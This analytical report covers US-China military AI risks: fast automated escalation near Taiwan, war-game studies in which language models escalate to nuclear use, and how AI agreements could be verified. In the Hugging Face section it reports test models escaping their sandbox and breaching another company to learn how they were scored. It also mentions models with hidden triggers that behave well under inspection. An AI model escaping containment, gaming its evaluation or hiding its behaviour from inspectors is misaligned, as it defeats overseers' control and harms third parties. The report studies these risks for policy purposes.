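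Suppose several American supply ships leave Japan and sail towards Taiwan. A PLA staff officer who already expects the United States to intervene asks an AI model whether the movement is consistent with an intervention. The model lists five reasons why it is and omits the annual exercise that explains it. To the officer's commander, the answer looks like independent support for the officer's view, although the model has only repeated it. The PLA hopes decision software will compensate for weak officers, but officers with poor judgement are less likely to notice when a model's answer merely agrees with them.

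### When there is no time to check

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack with its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. He was right, and according to the Irregular Warfare Center, satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile. Petrov had time to make that judgement because the system left a few minutes between the alarm and any response.

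Near Taiwan, people might have much less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, so a ship's crew has a good reason to let software begin its defence. A Chinese destroyer and a group of American drones, for example, might each have software that reacts automatically to threats. If the drones turned towards the ship to avoid a storm, the ship's software could class the turn as a likely attack and start jamming their radio links. The drones' software could then class the jamming as the start of an attack and call in more drones, and the ship's software would rate an attack as even more likely. Within a minute, officers on both sides would see evidence of a hostile act, although neither system had malfunctioned.

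*How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a similar war game, which its writer took part in at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. In the game's fictional crisis over Taiwan, an AI-enabled defensive system helped push the two countries to the brink of war. The organisers wrote that system into the script, so the game illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how likely it is.

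Speed can also weaken human checks once a war has begun. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign with the help of software that generated strike coordinates. That is about one target every 86 seconds. If ten people had divided the checking, they could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, although officers may have checked many targets before the war began.

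An American missile strike hit an Iranian school and killed more than 150 people. Military Times reports that the coordinates apparently came from old intelligence that did not show the school. Critics blamed AI, but former military officials and others blamed people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades. Such neglect makes automation riskier, because software can increase the number of targets much faster than the military can train people to check them.

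### When armies skip tests

An army that fears falling behind may deploy a system before learning how it fails, much as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut their precautions. In many of its public requests for AI, the PLA required results within three to six months, which leaves little time for testing in bad weather or under enemy jamming.

Very little public evidence links accidents to this kind of haste. In June 2025 the US Navy stopped an experiment after an unmanned vessel flipped a support boat, according to the AI Incident Database. The record doesn't show that competition with China contributed, and an experiment is the right place to discover such a fault.

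The same fault would be more serious on patrol. Suppose the PLA learns that the United States will station groups of drone boats near Taiwan next year, and orders its own within six months. It tests them in calm water with good radio links. On their first patrol, one boat loses its link, follows its last instruction and rams an American destroyer. Washington must decide whether the collision was a fault or an attack. Beijing could explain through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to open in September, but it may not yet know what happened. An honest explanation would also reveal a weakness in a new weapon, and American officers might not believe it.

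### What happens when language models play leaders?

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate version with three newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear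 war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
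| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use. Payne's scale places threats of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that went straight to such a threat would be counted even if it had fired nothing. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the game's accidents, which escalated already extreme choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of the games, a figure easily mistaken for the rate of nuclear use.

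Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the difference.

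A larger test in August 2026 produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested four American and four Chinese models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 percent. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time.

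The two sets of results differ partly because Payne's models made many decisions in each game. A model that chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, assuming each choice was independent. That is still far below Payne's rates. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing an opponent that escalates in return and from how the scenarios were written.

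The models' inconsistency may matter more to an army than their average aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek, which PLA units have often sought, was the least consistent. On 42 percent of these prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer could get either answer to the same question. GLM and DeepSeek made the most nuclear threats, but ERNIE, another Chinese model, chose nuclear options least often, so the results don't show that Chinese models are more aggressive in general.

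### Would officers behave like the models?

A few researchers have compared models with people. According to Payne's summary of a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found smaller differences. Both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and people were in the middle of the range. In political decisions, most models favoured diplomacy and coordination, as the human players did.

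Even a close match would not show how officers behave when a model advises them. An officer can reject the advice, ask a colleague or wait for better information. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format left out several such options, including consulting allies and sending a private message. In a smaller test that let models reject the listed choices, they did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Payne's instructions may also have encouraged aggression, because some scenarios described an opportunity that might never return and one leader's profile called for unpredictability.

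Small changes in presentation can also alter the results. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion, while prompts about norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the effect of language in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues, who used only English in their own test, report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. PLA officers would normally write in Chinese, so results from tests in English may not apply to them.

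Several of the nine models in the language experiment refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the researchers presented the decision as an academic game. A model's refusal in an ordinary chat therefore doesn't reliably show how it would behave inside military software, nor do its answers in a game reliably show what it would recommend in a real crisis. A better experiment would randomly assign officers to play the same crisis with or without an AI adviser, then compare their decisions. It should use the military version of the model, because that version's instructions and data could change the advice.

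### An attack that no government ordered

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began as a test at OpenAI. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI said they had identified as a likely source of answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that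 the models were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

OpenAI reportedly noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). So for a time, neither the victim nor OpenAI knew that an American company's test had caused it. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, said people would have considered the break-in "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

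A Chinese victim could make the same mistake about an American model. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, investigators might have traced them to American servers and then to a developer with Pentagon contracts. They would also know of reports that the National Security Agency uses AI against Chinese networks. They could reasonably guess that it was a state operation, and Washington would deny involvement whether or not they were right. Close ties between developers and armed forces therefore make an accident harder to explain, even when the military wasn't involved.

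Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and was relatively forgiving. Its chief executive quickly said that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If a city lost power during a military crisis, the national government would be under much more pressure to respond before it knew who was responsible.

### Could AI prevent mistakes?

AI also helped Hugging Face detect the attack. The company's software flagged a suspicious pattern, and other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for this analysis because safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests. Faster analysis could help a government recognise an accident before it retaliates, although Hugging Face learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward.

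People make dangerous mistakes without AI. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link had failed for about three hours, the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had returned, and the ship's system labelled two jets "unknown". Software that compared flight plans with radar tracks might have warned the crew, but it would have needed reliable data, which the ship lacked.

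Analysts disagree about whether AI would have made past nuclear crises safer. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that AI might have chosen war in three cases where people held back. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers an AI-started nuclear war unlikely any time soon. Neither view can be tested on past crises. Much would depend on whether AI gave the order or only sorted the evidence, though even sorting the evidence could influence the outcome, because leaders choose from the assessments and options that reach them.

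Better warning software would reduce false alarms, but most of the remaining alarms could still be false. Suppose an attack is being prepared on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of real preparations but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. It would produce between three and four false alarms a year, and only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If AI cut the false alarm rate by 90 percent, there would be one false alarm roughly every three years, but about 91 percent of alarms would still be false. Officers who had seen very few false alarms might also be more likely to believe the next one.

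## What have the two governments agreed, and could it be verified?

The United States and China have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, to talk regularly about AI, and to open a channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary says the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in major military actions, but Beijing's published accounts don't mention this. Neither government has offered a way to check any of these promises. Inspectors could probably detect a very large secret AI training run, but neither country has promised not to conduct one. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a person really decided to fire a weapon.

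### The nuclear statement of 2024

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published nearly the same wording, so this is their clearest agreement.

Under the statement, software could still interpret radar signals, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the final order. The statement isn't a treaty, so neither country would break international law by ignoring it. Biden left office two months later, and Xinhua's list of what Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 doesn't include the commitment. Even so, both governments probably intend to keep it, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

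### Beijing and Washington in 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Arms control specialists normally use "strategic stability" for a nuclear balance in which neither side would gain by striking first, but here it describes the whole relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the term.

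The May meeting led to more talks on AI but no rules. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views, calls the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. Fudan University was more hopeful and wrote that the meeting had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". By July, officials were planning a formal AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). It expected the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection to top the agenda in September.

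Economic officials met in New York shortly before the September summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but their published texts do not say that an incident must threaten national security to qualify.

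*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are almost identical. The accounts of the other meetings differ more:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability", with an emphasis on trade deals | "Strategic stability", with an emphasis on the principle |
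| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in major military actions | AI must always remain "under human control"; nothing about military decisions |

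The difference between "SI" and "AI" probably matters little, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the model involved wasn't advanced enough to count.

The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. If a Chinese drone boat rammed an American destroyer, officers would probably use the military channel. The AI channel seems better suited to a model that escapes from a company's test. Many incidents would not clearly belong to either channel. A cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, could come from a company, a criminal or an army.

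### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the claim about military AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him giving three versions of the agreement. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

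These are three different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second would leave out small actions, although Bessent didn't say how large an action must be to count as major. Under the third, a person would only have to take part in launching the operation, and software could choose every target afterwards.

Beijing's accounts don't directly support any of them. In Xinhua's English report, which the Chinese government published on its website, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese version adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy. Neither version mentions weapons or military decisions in connection with AI.

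Bessent may still be right despite the omission, because leaders often discuss more than their governments publish and Beijing has long endorsed the principle of human control. But these accounts don't mention military decisions, so a Chinese general could not learn from them what Xi had promised. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

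BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. The site mostly compiles other outlets' news, and neither Beijing's accounts nor Bessent's interview mentions "minimum guardrails", so the article is weak evidence of such an agreement.

It is also unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. The two governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The accounts of the Shenzhen summit don't mention a separate session. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit itself would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments may therefore count the leaders' conversation as the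 exchange, in which case the specialists who would have to make the channel work may not have met.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting, because the two countries still have to settle tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as Ng reported. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include details of the AI channel. A wider G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely, since the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology, according to Stan.

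### What counts as an incident?

In the fullest description of the channel, Bessent said it would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This suggests that the country where a developer is based would give the warning. But a criminal in a third country could run a Chinese open-weight model on a computer in Texas without its developer in Hangzhou knowing.

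The published texts also don't specify how serious an incident must be to require a report, how quickly a government must report it, or what the other government should do next. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

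Cold War agreements were more specific. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Each also could watch for launches by satellite, so it would notice one that had not been announced. Governments cannot give such notice of an AI accident, and the one responsible may be among the last to learn of it.

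In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Information Age reported that the government of Australia, a close American ally, did not learn about it until September. A similar accident in a Chinese network could go unreported for as long, even if Washington intended to use the channel, because a government can pass on only what companies tell it. A working channel would therefore need a domestic rule requiring developers to report incidents quickly.

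A warning channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary. Beijing has often withheld military contacts when relations were bad, which is when such a channel matters most.

### What the two governments say about global rules

Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that could make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times. A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

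Xi, by contrast, called in Washington for the two countries to develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He was answering a reporter who had suggested that the new arrangement, with its narrow focus on safety and alerts, looked more like Washington's approach than Beijing's, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Guo also said China would keep talking to the United States.

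The two governments differ less in their conduct. At a 2023 summit in The Hague, both endorsed a general call for responsible military AI. China did not endorse the more detailed document that the United States supported in Seoul the following year, and neither country signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. The Trump administration has become more hostile to such agreements, but China had already declined detailed commitments when the United States was willing to accept them.

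At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous ones. But it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and changes its own behaviour through learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict the PLA. The United States has generally preferred non-binding principles, and in November 2025 it voted against a General Assembly committee's resolution that encouraged progress towards international rules.

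China has also set up its own international organisation for AI cooperation, which it first proposed in 2025. Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026, mostly in the developing world. The organisation could help poorer countries use AI and give Beijing more influence over technical standards. But it can't check American laboratories unless the United States joins, which is very unlikely given the American attitude to global governance.

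Xi's call for coordination is partly sincere and partly convenient. China accepted a bilateral channel that falls well short of the UN system it says it wants, which suggests some real interest in avoiding accidents. But it also suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Trump's government has cooperated more with China than its statements suggest. It proposed the alert system and offered to exchange methods for testing models before release, although it also tightened chip controls days before Shenzhen.

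### How could outsiders check a limit on training?

A promise about very large training runs would be the easiest AI promise to verify, because such runs need so much equipment. If both governments promised to announce any run of more than 10^26 operations, a run at that threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H200, at the speed used earlier of 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year.

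Verification would begin with each government declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and the biggest training runs. A government could easily make a false declaration, but inspectors would then have a specific claim to test, and a single contradiction could expose the lie.

Inspectors would then count chips. Factories could give every advanced chip a serial number, and each government could record where its chips went. If a country declared a million chips but had secretly moved 8,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 500 at random would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.992^500). But this works only for declared chips, so it would miss smuggled chips and the output of a secret factory. China might already have enough unrecorded chips for one such run, since the middle estimate of smuggling for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips.

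Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared data centres. Each H200 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 29,000 of them would use about 40 megawatts. That is as much as a small town uses and would be hard to hide. The slower version with 8,000 chips would need only 11 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial site.

At declared sites, inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing. A company could claim that it was serving customers while it trained a new model. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so sensors on the cables between them could reveal it. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method:

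1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training data and settings.
3. Inspectors take some chips' stored fingerprints and ask the developer to show which training run they came from.
4. They repeat a short stretch of that run and check that it produces matching weights.

The method requires both countries to trust the part of the chip that stores the fingerprints. Chinese officials already suspect Nvidia of building back doors into its chips, and American officials would have similar doubts about Huawei. They might need a separate device that engineers from both countries have designed and examined.

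Even if governments could measure computation perfectly, it would still be only a rough guide to what a model can do. Moonshot nearly matched xAI's score with far less computation, so a limit set between the two amounts would have applied to xAI's model but not to Moonshot's. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly as methods improved, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

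### Testing models and using intelligence

Inspectors could also test the models, for example to measure how well they hack or whether their safeguards work. A fingerprint of the tested model would show whether the developer had changed it since. But it couldn't show that the army used the same model, and an engineer could remove many safeguards in a few hours by training the model a little more. A model with a hidden trigger might also behave well throughout the inspection.

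The United States has an advantage in testing because Chinese developers release their models openly. American testers can download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 without permission, as a government laboratory has already done, but Chinese testers can't download the leading closed American models. Any exchange of testing results would therefore require more of American companies, which would have to reveal information they now keep private. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

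Intelligence agencies can check promises without the other government's consent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement had no inspectors, but American security firms could watch their customers' networks, and the following year one of them, FireEye, reported a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins. By 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying that China had broken the promise. Intelligence could reveal a general pattern, but China denied the accusation, and the US government could not publish its best evidence without exposing its sources.

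These methods suit some promises much better than others:

| Promise | Status | Most useful check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Agreed in 2024 | Intelligence about command systems | Governments guard these systems more closely than almost anything else |
| Governments warn each other about AI incidents | Channel agreed in 2026, with no published rules | Comparing warnings with incidents that become public | Some incidents never become public |
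| Governments exchange testing methods | Expected by the American side | Running the same tests on the same model | A shared method may not be the one developers use |
| People are involved in major military actions | Reported only by the American side | Records of orders, and intelligence | Approval may be a formality |
| No secret training run above a set size | Not agreed | Chip counts and monitoring of data centres | Unrecorded chips and more efficient methods |

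### Why is human involvement so hard to check?

Arms control has worked best with objects that are slow to build and hard to hide, such as missile silos. An inspector who counts silos can be fairly sure that the number will be similar a month later. But whether a weapon needs human approval to fire can depend on a software setting, so a military could set a drone to require an officer's approval during an inspection and to fire by itself the next day.

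The word "involved" is so loose that neither army may need to change much. The promise would clearly rule out only a machine that began a war by itself. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. China's definition of autonomous weapons at the UN leaves out any weapon that a person can switch off. Under either approach, a commander could launch a swarm of drones, let it choose and attack hundreds of targets, and still claim that a person was involved.

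A stricter promise would require an officer to approve every target. The army could log each approval in a sealed electronic record, in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting an entry would leave a trace. But if an officer approved 1,000 targets in a day, the record would not show whether the officer had studied the evidence. It would also reveal how the army chooses targets, so no army would willingly show it to a rival. A neutral body could hold the record in encrypted form and open it after a disputed incident, but the most serious violations would probably occur during a war, when neither government would be likely to cooperate.

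Both militaries also have reasons to avoid a strict promise. The Pentagon has argued, in its dispute with Anthropic, that missile defence might leave no time for a person to aim. US officials could reconcile that argument with the Shenzhen pledge by saying that shooting down a missile isn't a major military action. If the Chinese military made the same exception, the two sides' automated defences could still react to each other near Taiwan.

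A promise that nobody can verify may still be useful. It can give a cautious officer grounds to object to a new weapon, and it makes a violation more embarrassing if it becomes known. But neither government should assume, because of such a promise, that the other requires a person's approval before its weapons are used.

### Could inspectors enter the laboratories?

Verifying almost any serious limit on frontier models would require access to private companies. Companies worry that inspectors would steal their work, and American developers already accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through false accounts. Military work adds a second obstacle because some of the evidence would be a state secret.

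Under China's military-civil fusion, commercial and military work may share a building. If Beijing kept inspectors out of the rooms used for military work, Washington would suspect forbidden work was happening there. If Beijing let them in, they might learn about Chinese weapons. A company could even accept a small PLA contract so that military secrecy would keep inspectors out.

Chinese inspectors would face the same problem in the United States, where the leading developers also have military customers. Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials examine Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency uses against Chinese networks, or question the people who built it. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American assurance that the commercial part of the company was separate from its military work.

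The treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, hid much of its biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system proposed by other countries, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose drug companies' secrets and its own biodefence work.

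Chemical weapons inspectors have had more success with a method called managed access. The site's owner can cover equipment, remove papers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but must find another way to answer their questions. Similarly, an AI company could let inspectors run agreed tests on a computer inside its building but not copy the model's weights.

Military data centres would probably need different treatment. Each government could declare where they are and let outsiders measure only their electricity use, which would show the maximum amount of computing that could have been done there but not its purpose. This could help detect a very large training run but would reveal almost nothing about smaller military models. It would also require companies to keep military and commercial work on separate machines, which both governments' current policies make harder.
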